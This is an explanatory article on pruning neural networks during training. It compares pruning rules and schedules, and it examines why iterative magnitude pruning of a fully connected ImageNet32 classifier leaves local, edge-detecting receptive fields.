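# Pruning a Fully Connected Network During Training: Which Connections Survive, and Whether the Result Is Easier to Interpret

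## How connections are removed while a network trains

Pruning removes connections from a neural network by setting some of its weights to zero and normally keeping them there. Engineers mostly prune to save memory, energy and computing time, but some early researchers did it because they thought a person might be able to understand a network with few connections. Whether a person can depends partly on which connections the pruning rule keeps.

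A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In a fully connected, or dense, network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has its own weight. LeNet-300-100, a small network that many pruning experiments use, classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. These feed 300 units, which feed 100 units, which feed 10 outputs, one for each digit, for a total of 266,200 weights.

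Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent uses it to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with the step size set by a learning rate, and repeats this many thousands of times. Ordinary gradient descent almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a network that starts dense stays dense unless another rule removes connections.

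A network that starts dense and ends sparse has every connection available at first, and training helps decide which ones to remove. A mask, which is a table of ones and zeros, marks the weights the network keeps. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero, so a 90% sparse network has a tenth of its weights left. Some papers report the share left instead. Activation sparsity is a different property, the share of unit outputs that are zero on a given input.

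*Sparsest Models Elude Pruning* (Zhang and Papyan, 2024) distinguishes this dense-to-sparse approach from two others. Some methods prune at initialisation, before training, and some start with few connections and keep exchanging them for new ones. Dense-to-sparse methods save resources once the network is in use, but not during training.

### Smallest magnitude

The simplest method uses a weight's absolute value as a proxy for its importance. It trains the network, sets the smallest weights by this measure to zero, then trains the remaining ones further so that they can compensate.

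This rule can sort connections within each layer or across the whole network. Stier, Darji and Granitzer (2021), in *Experiments on Properties of Hidden Structures of Sparse Neural Networks*, tried both on small MNIST networks. Sorting across all layers gave 97.5% accuracy at 80% compression, half a percentage point better than the unpruned network. Removing an equal amount from each layer did significantly worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suggest that in deeper networks, removing the same percentage from every layer turns the small layers into bottlenecks. In VGG-19, an image classifier, the first layer has only 1,728 parameters, while the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million.

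### Estimated damage to the loss

A small weight can still matter a great deal if the loss is sensitive to it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), therefore defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss that its deletion would cause. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take far too long, so they predicted the change from the local shape of the loss. If each weight $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$, the loss $E$ changes by

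$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope for weight $i$, $h_{ii}$ is the curvature (how fast that slope itself changes), and $h_{ij}$ describes how two weights interact. Three approximations remove everything except the middle sum. Once training has converged the slopes are zero, so the first sum vanishes. Assuming that several deletions together cost the sum of their separate costs removes the interactions. Assuming that the loss is nearly quadratic removes the remainder. Deleting weight $k$ means a change of $-u_k$, which leaves a saliency of

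$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2.$$

The procedure is to train the network, compute the curvatures, delete some weights with low saliency, and train again. The curvatures take about as much computation as the gradient.

Optimal Brain Damage and magnitude pruning can remove different weights. For example, if one weight is 0.5 and has a curvature of 40, deleting it raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 40 × 0.5² = 5. If another weight is 2 and has a curvature of 1, deleting it raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.5 because it is smaller, while Optimal Brain Damage removes the weight of 2 because deleting it raises the loss less. If all curvatures were equal, the two rules would rank the weights in the same order.

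Le Cun and colleagues tested their rule on a network that classified handwritten postcode digits. Its designers had already wired it sparsely rather than fully, with about 100,000 connections controlled by 2,578 free parameters. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the loss significantly less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same plot. The predicted increase in loss matched the actual increase for up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the rule's neglect of interactions between parameters began to matter. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance.

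Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that magnitude methods often remove the wrong weights, because a small weight can be necessary for low error. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses all the second derivatives, including those that capture interactions between weights, and adjusts the surviving weights after each deletion. It is computationally demanding because the full table of second derivatives has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, which was already about 6.5 million for the postcode network.

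It is less clear how much the better estimate helps in practice. On the MNIST networks of Stier and colleagues, Optimal Brain Damage performed nearly the same as magnitude pruning, and they judged it worth the extra computation only when few parameters remain. Their procedure retrained the network after pruning, and retraining can make up for much of the damage from removing the wrong connections. Two rules could reach similar accuracy while keeping different weights, which is a slight problem for anyone who wants to interpret the surviving connections.

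### An L1 or decay penalty

An L1 penalty shrinks weights throughout training instead of deleting them at chosen moments. It adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. The slope of $|w|$ has the same size for every nonzero weight, so the penalty pulls large and small weights towards zero by the same amount in each update. A weight stays away from zero only if the gradient of the loss on the training data pushes it away at least as strongly.

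If an L1 penalty pulls each weight toward zero by 0.001 per update, a weight of 0.5 that makes no difference to the task reaches zero after 500 updates. Ordinary weight decay penalises the square of each weight, so its pull shrinks in proportion to the weight. If it multiplied the same weight by 0.999 at each update, the weight would be about 0.30 after 500 updates and would never reach exactly zero. Plain gradient steps with an L1 penalty tend to overshoot zero and jitter around it, so implementations often set weights smaller in magnitude than a cut-off to zero. β-LASSO uses a more aggressive cut-off. A penalty can also be larger for long connections than for short ones.

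The L1 pull shrinks useful weights along with useless ones. Le Cun and colleagues noted that the decay schemes of their day also slowed learning significantly and needed finely tuned coefficients to avoid catastrophic effects. They observed that magnitude pruning and decay are closely related. If one repeatedly deletes small weights and retrains, in ever smaller doses, the procedure becomes continuous decay that acts fastest on the smallest weights.

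### Learned on/off gates

The most direct penalty would add a fixed amount to the loss for each nonzero weight, whatever its size. This is a penalty on L0, the number of nonzero weights. Gradient descent cannot minimize it directly, because a count changes in whole-number jumps and has no useful slope. Trying every possible mask is feasible only for the smallest networks.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, got round this by multiplying each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 and training the odds that the gate is open. For each gate the method works as follows:

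1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and compute $s = \text{Sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha)/\beta\big)$. The trainable quantity $\log \alpha$ shifts the draw towards open or shut, and the temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly draws crowd towards the two ends.
2. Stretch $s$ from the range between 0 and 1 to a slightly wider one, for example from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Clip the result back to the range from 0 to 1. Everything that fell below 0 becomes exactly 0, and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1.
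4. Add to the loss a multiple of the probability that the gate is not zero. This probability changes smoothly with $\log \alpha$, so gradient descent can reduce it.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\log \alpha = 0$, the gate is nonzero in about 77% of draws. If training lowers $\log \alpha$ to −3, the figure falls to about 14%. After training, a fixed formula replaces the random draw, and at $\log \alpha = -3$ it sets the gate to exactly zero, which removes the weight. The penalty does not shrink the weights that remain.

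Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, found this rule unreliable on larger networks, though in principle it is the cleanest. They ran more than 4,000 experiments on two networks, a Transformer that translated English into German and ResNet-50, an image classifier. On the Transformer, gates did well at low and moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning did better at high sparsity. Magnitude pruning also trained the Transformer 1.24 times faster. On ResNet-50, hundreds of attempts with gates produced either full accuracy with no sparsity or sparsity with accuracy near random guessing. The switch from random to fixed gates may be part of the problem. A gate that is shut in 10% of training draws sets its weight to zero in those draws, but the final network still contains the weight.

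Researchers still use gates when they want a model that people can read. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses them to model how materials respond to load, on the grounds that having many active parameters makes the learned response harder to interpret.

*Pruning as Evolution* (Shah and Khan, 2026) also attaches a multiplier to each unit. The multiplier grows or decays during training according to what the unit contributes, without a pruning schedule. In the paper's MNIST test, however, the sparse networks came from a hard cut after training, and a 50% cut lowered accuracy from nearly 98% to about 88%.

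### Keeping only the largest weights after every update

The last rule applies magnitude pruning continuously. After each gradient update, it keeps a set share of the entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. The next gradient is still computed for all the weights, including the zeroed ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, lowering the share from 100% to a small target during training.

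The number of weights the network can keep is limited at every training step, and the limit falls gradually so that the remaining weights can adjust as others are removed. This limit is an exact number chosen in advance, whereas with an L1 penalty or gates, one sets the strength of a penalty and finds out afterwards how many weights remain.

### Schedules

Removing 90% of the weights at a stroke can wreck a network beyond repair, so most methods spread the removal out. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, proposed a schedule that has become a standard. It raises sparsity from a starting value $s_i$ to a target $s_f$ along a cubic curve:

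$$s(p) = s_f - (s_f - s_i)\,(1 - p)^3$$

Here $p$ is the share of the pruning period that has elapsed, from 0 to 1. The software updates the mask at regular intervals, and Zhu and Gupta found that any interval between 100 and 1,000 training steps worked about equally well. For a network that starts dense and has a 90% sparsity target, sparsity at the halfway point is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5³) = 78.75%, compared with 45% under a linear schedule.

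| Share of the pruning period elapsed | Sparsity, cubic schedule | Sparsity, linear schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.0% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 78.75% | 45.0% |
| 75% | 88.6% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Gradual pruning removes connections quickly while redundant ones are plentiful and slowly once few are left. The learning rate must be high enough for the network to recover from the damage, but low enough that the weights have settled and their sizes are a useful guide to which connections to remove. When Zhu and Gupta pruned InceptionV3, an image classifier, to 87.5% sparsity, accuracy nearly collapsed at one point, then recovered almost as quickly. The final network scored 74.6%, against 78.1% for the dense one. At 50% sparsity, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

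They also compared pruning a large network during training with building a smaller one. A MobileNet (a compact image classifier) pruned by 90% kept 0.46 million weights and reached 61.8% accuracy, while a dense MobileNet with the same number of weights reached 50.6%.

Direct comparisons favour the cubic schedule. In *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (2022), a small image classifier pruned to 99% sparsity reached 62.7% accuracy after one cycle of cubic pruning, 47.6% with a linear schedule and 39.9% with a step schedule. *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the cubic schedule also outperformed the linear one for a language model with seven billion parameters at 60% sparsity. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still uses the cubic schedule to prune language models, then freezes the mask and continues training.

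### Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

A different schedule goes back to the beginning after every round of removal. Frankle and Carbin used the following steps:

1. Give the network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train it.
3. Remove a fixed percentage of the weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Return each surviving weight to its saved initial value, and repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

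Iterative magnitude pruning repeatedly trains the network and removes a percentage of the remaining weights, starting with those closest to zero. Later versions often reset the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. If each round removes 30% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the original weights, but require training the network ten times.

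Frankle and Carbin asked whether a sparse network found in this way could have learned the task on its own from the start. In their lottery ticket hypothesis, they proposed that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from its original initial values, matches the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Earlier experience had suggested that sparse networks could not learn the task alone from the start.

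When LeNet-300-100 was pruned to 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its accuracy fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. Frankle and Carbin then kept the same pattern of connections but drew new random initial weights. These networks learned more slowly the more they were pruned. Their accuracy began to drop when 21% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets, which kept their original initial weights. The pattern of connections therefore could not explain the winning tickets' performance by itself. Frankle and Carbin still suspected that the pattern carries information. They proposed that the structure of a winning ticket encodes a bias suited to the task, because so much training data went into finding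 it.

Winning tickets are harder to find in larger networks. Frankle and Carbin tested two deeper image networks at the usual learning rate. In one, they found winning tickets only when they raised the rate gradually at the start of training, and in the other they found none at the full rate even then. Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on ResNet-50 or the Transformer. In all their comparisons, a sparse network trained from scratch did worse than one pruned during training, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. Both groups found that heavily pruned networks do poorly when they start from new random weights, but it is still disputed whether restoring the original initial values fixes this outside small tasks.

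### When a removed weight can return

Some pruning rules remove connections permanently. Optimal Brain Damage sets a weight to zero and freezes it there, though Le Cun and colleagues mention variants that let deleted weights adapt again. Iterative magnitude pruning never restores a removed weight in a later round.

Under an L1 penalty, a weight at zero still has a gradient and can become nonzero again if the gradient from the data is strong enough to overcome the penalty. A closed gate can reopen as long as training still samples gates at random. When the rule keeps only the largest weights after every update, a zeroed weight can also return, but it starts each step from zero, so a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight being kept.

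Accounts of Zhu and Gupta's method conflict over whether masked weights are updated. Zhu and Gupta write that they are not, while Gale and colleagues, who used the published software, write that they are and that they can reactivate. Even without updates, it seems a masked weight could return before the mask freezes, because its value is kept and a surviving weight could later shrink below it.

Allowing removed weights to return appears to improve accuracy. *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* repeats the whole pruning schedule five times, and weights removed in one cycle can come back in the next. With the cubic schedule, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 67.6% over the five cycles, and the mask kept changing. A control that trained just as long with the first mask fixed ended at 64.1%. This suggests that many of the first choices were not the best available, so any single mask should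 be interpreted with care.

Zhang and Papyan compared pruning methods on the task of separating two interlocking, square-cornered spirals. The task has two inputs and one output, and is simple enough to search directly for very sparse networks. Their search found a network with 30 nonzero parameters that exceeded 95% accuracy, while the best pruning method, iterative magnitude pruning, took 44 to reach that accuracy. Even on this simple task, drawings of the pruned networks showed disconnected paths, in which a surviving weight leads to a unit with no path to the output or comes from a unit that receives no input. Such a weight contributes nothing to the computation but can still be large, so it can't be identified by its size.

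### Early work on readable networks

According to Stier and colleagues, Sietsma and others were the first to prune hidden units by their effect on the error, in 1988. Skeletonization, which scored whole units by relevance, and several decay penalties followed within about a year. Most of this work aimed at smaller networks that would generalise better to new data, though Hassibi and Stork also listed rule extraction as a possible benefit.

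Readability was a central aim for Masumi Ishikawa, whose structural learning with forgetting adds a steady decay of the weights to ordinary training. Ishikawa (1992), in a Japanese article on modular networks, described how unnecessary links fade out and leave a skeleton, and how modules can form in the process. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994) complained that the hidden units of trained networks are hard to interpret, and used the method to find explicit logical rules that separate edible from poisonous mushrooms. A person can check these rules against the data, unlike most claims that a sparse network is "simpler". Ishikawa (1996), in *Structural learning with forgetting*, extended the method to other problems, including classifying irises and predicting time series.

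### What "interpretable" can mean

Later experiments use the word for at least five different things, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

A unit is nameable if it responds to something a person can put into words. Gao and colleagues found units in their sparse language models that respond, for example, to text following a single quotation mark. Nameable units are harder to find in dense networks. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. Removing connections might discourage superposition, since a concept spread over many units needs many weights to read and write it.

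Separable modules can be structural or functional. A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to other units. The weights alone are enough to identify it. A functional module is a group of units that together perform an identifiable part of the task. Identifying one requires an intervention, usually ablation, which means setting a unit or weight to zero, or a unit to its average value, and seeing what changes. A network may have clear structural modules that do not correspond to any division of the task.

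A circuit is the set of units and connections said to produce one behaviour of a model. Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that remain after they ablate as much as possible while the model still performs the task. Fewer edges leave less to read, but they call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. An extracted circuit also has to be faithful, meaning that it works as the whole model does.

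An explainable weight is a narrower idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each individual connection does. Only nonzero weights need explaining, but each may take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each one. An account of a weight's role in one task can therefore be correct and still leave most of what it does unexplained.

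Finally, an explanation may allow correct predictions about new inputs. Gao and colleagues worked out how one model counts nested brackets, predicted that it would fail on longer lists, and found that it did. Such a prediction is much easier to refute than a label given to a unit after looking at the examples that activate it most strongly.

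## Which connections survive in a pruned image classifier

In the first layer of an image classifier, each weight connects one unit to one pixel, so a person can draw a unit's mask as a small picture with a dot for each remaining connection. If the dots form a compact patch, the picture at least shows which part of the image the unit responds to, called its receptive field. A receptive field is local when it covers only a small part of the image. If the dots are scattered across the image, the network is smaller but hardly easier to read.

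Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have local receptive fields from the start. Each unit connects to a small square of pixels, and the same weights apply at every position. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way before training. Any local masks it develops must therefore come from the images and the task.

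Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, pruned a fully connected image classifier and found that most of the surviving first-layer connections formed local patches, some of which worked as edge detectors.

### The network and its accuracy

The images came from ImageNet32, which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*. It contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the network has 3,072 inputs. These feed three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, followed by 1,000 outputs. The first hidden layer starts with more than 3.1 million weights.

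Pellegrini and Biroli used iterative magnitude pruning. In each round they trained for 100,000 steps, removed the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each hidden layer, and reset the rest to their values from step 1,000 of the first run. Thirteen rounds leave about 1% of the weights.

Before pruning, the network correctly classified less than 9% of the validation images, which it had not trained on. After pruning removed 99% of the weights in its hidden layers, it classified more than 12% correctly.

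Both figures are low, though random guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. The photographs are hard to tell apart at this resolution, and Pellegrini and Biroli kept the network simple so they could analyse it fully. They also avoided augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, because it could have favoured detectors that work at every position. A table in *Collegial Ensembles* (2020) lists an accuracy of about 59% for a convolutional network on the same collection.

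Local masks also appeared when each layer had between 256 and 4,096 units, and when the network had four or five hidden layers instead of three.

### Measuring whether a mask is local

To measure locality, Pellegrini and Biroli counted pairs of pixels that connect to the same unit. Let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if the weight from pixel $i$ to unit $j$ remains, and 0 if it is gone. The displacement $\mathbf{d}$ between two pixels is the number of columns and rows from one to the other. For each displacement, the count is

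$$S(\mathbf{d}) = \sum_j \;\sum_{i,i' \,:\, \mathbf{d}_{ii'} = \mathbf{d}} m_{ij}\, m_{i'j}$$

The product is 1 only if both pixels still connect to unit $j$. If $S$ is large at short displacements and small at long ones, pixels that share a unit lie close together.

For example, suppose two units each have three connections to a greyscale image of 4 by 4 pixels. The pixels connected to one unit form a vertical line, and those connected to the other are scattered. Each unit has six pairs of pixels, because every pair counts once in each direction.

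| Unit | Connected pixels (column, row) | Contribution to $S(\mathbf{d})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Line | (2,1), (2,2), (2,3) | 2 each at (0,1) and (0,−1); 1 each at (0,2) and (0,−2) |
| Scattered | (1,1), (4,2), (2,4) | 1 each at (3,1), (−3,−1), (1,3), (−1,−3), (−2,2) and (2,−2) |

The line puts four of its six pairs at a distance of one pixel. The scattered unit has no pair closer than 2.8 pixels.

Short displacements are more common than long ones even without locality, because any image has more pairs of nearby pixels than distant ones. In a 32 by 32 image, 992 pairs of pixels are one column apart in the same row, but only 512 are 16 columns apart. Pellegrini and Biroli therefore compared their counts with those of unpruned and randomly pruned layers, whose counts fall off much more slowly with distance.

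In the pruned network, the counts were concentrated at short displacements, both within one colour channel and between channels. This concentration increased as pruning went on, and it held for all units except those with the fewest connections. Vertical and horizontal displacements were slightly more common than diagonal ones. To test whether the pixel grid caused this, Pellegrini and Biroli rotated every image by 20 degrees and trained again. The preferred directions rotated too, so they came from the photographs, presumably because these contain many vertical and horizontal edges.

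### Edge and colour detectors

Pruning left a small number of first-layer units with far more inputs than random removal would have. Removing 99% of the weights at random would have left each unit with about 31 inputs, with little variation.

Pellegrini and Biroli drew the masks of the 30 most connected units. Some were single compact patches, some were pairs of patches mirrored left to right, and some followed the border of the image. Several kept the same pixels in more than one colour channel. Many were elongated vertically or horizontally, and some consisted of parallel lines one or two pixels apart.

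A mask shows only where a unit's inputs lie, so one also has to look at the weights to find out what the unit detects. In a selection of units from the most connected 5%, positive and negative weights alternated across the long direction of the mask, which makes these units edge detectors. Suppose a unit has a weight of +1 from each of three pixels in one column and −1 from each of the three pixels beside them. On an even patch with a brightness of 0.8, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. If the first column has a brightness of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the sum is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Other units responded to contrasts between patches of colour. Trained convolutional networks and the visual cortex contain similar detectors.

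Pellegrini and Biroli chose these examples by hand, so they show that such detectors exist but not how common they are. Units near the middle of the ranking, with about 20 connections each, had no clear structure.

Similar detectors occurred at several positions in the image, as they would in a convolutional network. The match is only approximate, because each unit in a fully connected network has its own weights. Connections were also denser at the centre of the image, where the subject of a photograph usually is. To remove this bias, Pellegrini and Biroli shifted every image by a random amount and wrapped it around at the edges. The masks were still local, with stripes and patches in many orientations. However, accuracy on normal images was lower and peaked with about 8% of the weights left instead of 1%.

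They also tested whether the well-connected units mattered by removing whole first-layer units from the finished network without retraining, starting with either the most or the least connected. Accuracy fell much faster when the most connected units were removed first. Some difference is to be expected, since these units have more weights, but the test shows that the network relies on the units with the clearest masks.

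Units in the second hidden layer take their inputs from first-layer units instead of pixels. Pellegrini and Biroli gave each of them an effective mask containing every pixel connected to the unit by a path of surviving weights. With 0.3% of the weights left, these masks were still fairly local. The most connected second-layer units often combined similar first-layer detectors at neighbouring positions, as convolutional networks do to build larger features from small ones. In the third layer, the masks covered most of the image. An effective mask includes a pixel whether its influence is strong or negligible, so it is less informative about a unit than a first-layer mask.

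### When the masks look random

The local masks depended on a lot of data. Pellegrini and Biroli repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller subsets of the images, down to 2%. The gain in accuracy from pruning shrank and then disappeared, the number of connections per unit came to match random pruning, and the masks stopped being local. Units with few connections lost their local masks first, and with 30% of the images, only some of the more connected units still had them.

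Even 5% of ImageNet32 is about 64,000 images, more than all of CIFAR-10, which many pruning experiments use. The two datasets are not directly comparable, because ImageNet32 has 1,000 categories and CIFAR-10 has ten. Still, finding shapeless masks after pruning a fully connected network on a small dataset doesn't show that pruning never produces local ones.

Pellegrini and Biroli explain the effect in terms of signal and noise. A trained weight depends partly on what the training images have in common and partly on chance features of the particular examples. With few images, the chance part becomes as large as the useful part, so a weight's size no longer shows whether the connection is useful.

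Which connections survive depends on the task as well as the images. Pellegrini and Biroli used the same photographs but grouped the 1,000 categories into ten classes in different ways. One grouping was meaningful, with classes such as dogs, other mammals, and birds with reptiles. Another used the last digit of each category's number, so every class was an arbitrary mixture. The network reached over 36% accuracy on the meaningful classes and at most 13% on the arbitrary ones, where guessing gives about 10%. Pruning improved accuracy and left local masks only for the meaningful classes. For the arbitrary classes, the masks looked like those of random pruning at every level of connectivity. Two mixed groupings gave results in between.

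The photographs contain the same edges whatever the labels are. A network that mostly memorises its examples apparently does not need general edge detectors, so their weights do not grow larger than the others. The surviving connections therefore reflect what the network learned as well as what its inputs look like.

Equally sparse networks can also differ a good deal in how readable they are, depending on the pruning rule. One-shot pruning, which trains the network once and removes all the unwanted weights together, leaves noisier and less local masks than iterative pruning at the same sparsity. Pellegrini and Biroli compared several procedures in a revised version of their paper, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), and found iterative magnitude pruning particularly effective. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity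 Regime* (2026) describes a different rule, which removes units that closely resemble others in the same layer. This rule produced clearer spatial patterns than other methods that pruned to the same number of parameters.

### Why neighbouring pixels might survive together

Magnitude pruning does not use pixel positions, so it is not obvious why a unit's surviving connections should come from neighbouring pixels. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on the statistics of images.

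They built on *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022), in which local receptive fields emerged without pruning. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to sort synthetic images by how far apart their pixels remain correlated. When the images had sharp edges, about half the units developed local receptive fields.

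Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same pixel means and covariances as the original images. Covariances describe how pairs of pixels vary together. A Gaussian distribution depends only on means and covariances, so the new images were blurry, because sharp edges involve relations among more than two pixels. The network classified them almost as accurately as the originals, but no unit developed a local receptive field.

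Redman and colleagues suspected that iterative pruning strengthens this effect. They looked at each unit's preactivation $\lambda$, the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, and measured its kurtosis over many images:

$$\text{kurt}(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda - \bar\lambda)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda - \bar\lambda)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average preactivation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the images. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a preactivation is 0 for 90% of images, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, the averages of the squared deviation and of its fourth power are both 0.1, so the kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. If it is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, the kurtosis is 1. An edge detector tends to have a high kurtosis, because its preactivation is near zero on smooth patches and large on the few patches that contain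 the edge it detects.

Redman and colleagues hypothesize that iterative magnitude pruning produces local receptive fields by maximizing the kurtosis of the preactivations. They suggest a feedback loop in which less Gaussian preactivations make the masks more local, which in turn makes the preactivations even less Gaussian. They tested this on a network like Pellegrini and Biroli's, but with two hidden layers instead of three and smaller training batches.

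### A Gaussian copy of the photographs

Redman and colleagues first trained and pruned the network on a Gaussian copy of ImageNet32, which preserves only the means and covariances of the real images. The method came from Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), who trained an image classifier on such a copy of CIFAR-10 in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. For about the first 50 training steps, their classifier did as well on real images as one trained on real images, then fell behind. Means and covariances are therefore enough for the earliest stage of learning, but later stages use more complex patterns.

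After ten rounds of pruning on the Gaussian copy, the masks were diffuse and had no obvious structure. Redman and colleagues measured their width by fitting a bell-shaped curve to each unit's displacement count, and found them much wider than those from real photographs.

The copy was rough. Redman and colleagues fitted it to an average of 100 images per category, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The covariances of 1,024 pixels are 524,800 separate numbers, too many to estimate well from 100 images. They also fitted each colour channel separately, so the copy seems to have lost the correlations between colours as well as the sharp edges.

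It is also unclear how well the network learned to classify the copy, since Redman and colleagues used it only to look for local masks. In Pellegrini and Biroli's experiments, masks stopped being local whenever the network learned poorly, regardless of the images. Ingrosso and Goldt's synthetic images give clearer evidence, because accuracy hardly changed when the local fields disappeared.

### Iterative, one-shot and random pruning

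Redman and colleagues then compared iterative, one-shot and random pruning on real photographs at the same levels of sparsity. Iterative and one-shot pruning both gave much narrower masks than random pruning. They also raised the kurtosis of the preactivations, while random pruning did not, so having fewer weights does not alone explain the rise.

Under iterative pruning, the kurtosis increased in almost every round and ended higher than under one-shot pruning. As sparsity increased, the kurtosis rose above its one-shot value before the iterative masks became narrower. One would expect this order if the kurtosis causes the locality, but a third factor could also raise the kurtosis first and narrow the masks later.

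### The cavity score of a single weight

The comparison of methods doesn't show whether pruning picks the right weights for raising the kurtosis. To find out, Redman and colleagues borrowed an idea from statistical physics, the cavity method, which removes one element of a system to see how the rest changes. For a weight $W_{ij}$ in the first layer, they computed the kurtosis of unit $i$ with and without that weight. When the kurtosis is above 3, the cavity score is

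$$\text{cavity}(W_{ij}) = \frac{\text{kurt}\big(\lambda_i \text{ without } W_{ij}\big) - \text{kurt}(\lambda_i)}{\text{kurt}(\lambda_i)}$$

The sign is reversed when the kurtosis is below 3, so a positive score always means that removing the weight makes the preactivation less Gaussian. For example, if the kurtosis is 4 and rises to 4.1 without the weight, the score is +0.025. If it falls to 3.8, the score is −0.05.

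The pruning runs were already complete, so Redman and colleagues knew in which round each weight would be removed. They grouped the weights by that round and averaged each group's scores, using the values to which each round resets the weights. Before any pruning, the average score was positive for weights that would be removed in the first two rounds, about zero for those in the third, and negative for those in later rounds.

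They recomputed the scores after every round, and the same pattern held each time. For example, the weights pruned in the eighth round had a negative average score after each of the first six rounds and a positive one after the seventh. So, on average, pruning removed weights just when removing them would make the preactivations less Gaussian.

The cavity scores were not strongly related to the size of the weights, which is puzzling because magnitude pruning selects weights by size alone. The scores use the weights' values at the start of each round, while pruning uses their values at the end, so training must shrink the weights with positive scores during the round. The scores do not explain why this happens.

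### What remains a conjecture

The measurements show that, in this network, iterative pruning raises the kurtosis more than one-shot pruning does and removes weights in an order that fits the hypothesis. Together with the results from the synthetic images, they also make it likely that local masks require images with non-Gaussian structure. Such images are not enough on their own, since Pellegrini and Biroli found no local masks when they used real photographs with arbitrary classes.

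The claim that pruning raises the kurtosis *as much as possible* is still a conjecture. Proving it would require comparing every possible choice of weights to remove, which Redman and colleagues say is infeasible. The cavity score applies to one weight at a time, whereas each round of pruning removes many at once. The results are group averages, and a group with a positive average can include many weights with negative scores.

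No one has shown that higher kurtosis causes the masks to become local. A direct test would be to prune by cavity score instead of size and see whether local fields appear. Redman and colleagues suggest using the score in new pruning algorithms but have not tried it.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that preactivation kurtosis is not an appropriate measure for explaining locality. They studied how a single unit learns from synthetic data without pruning, and found that locality depends on the distribution of individual pixel values. If these values cluster near two extremes, so that their kurtosis is well below 3, the unit's weights become local. If their kurtosis is well above 3, the weights form a wave across the whole input. The weights still formed a wave when the data were constructed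 to give the preactivations infinite kurtosis.

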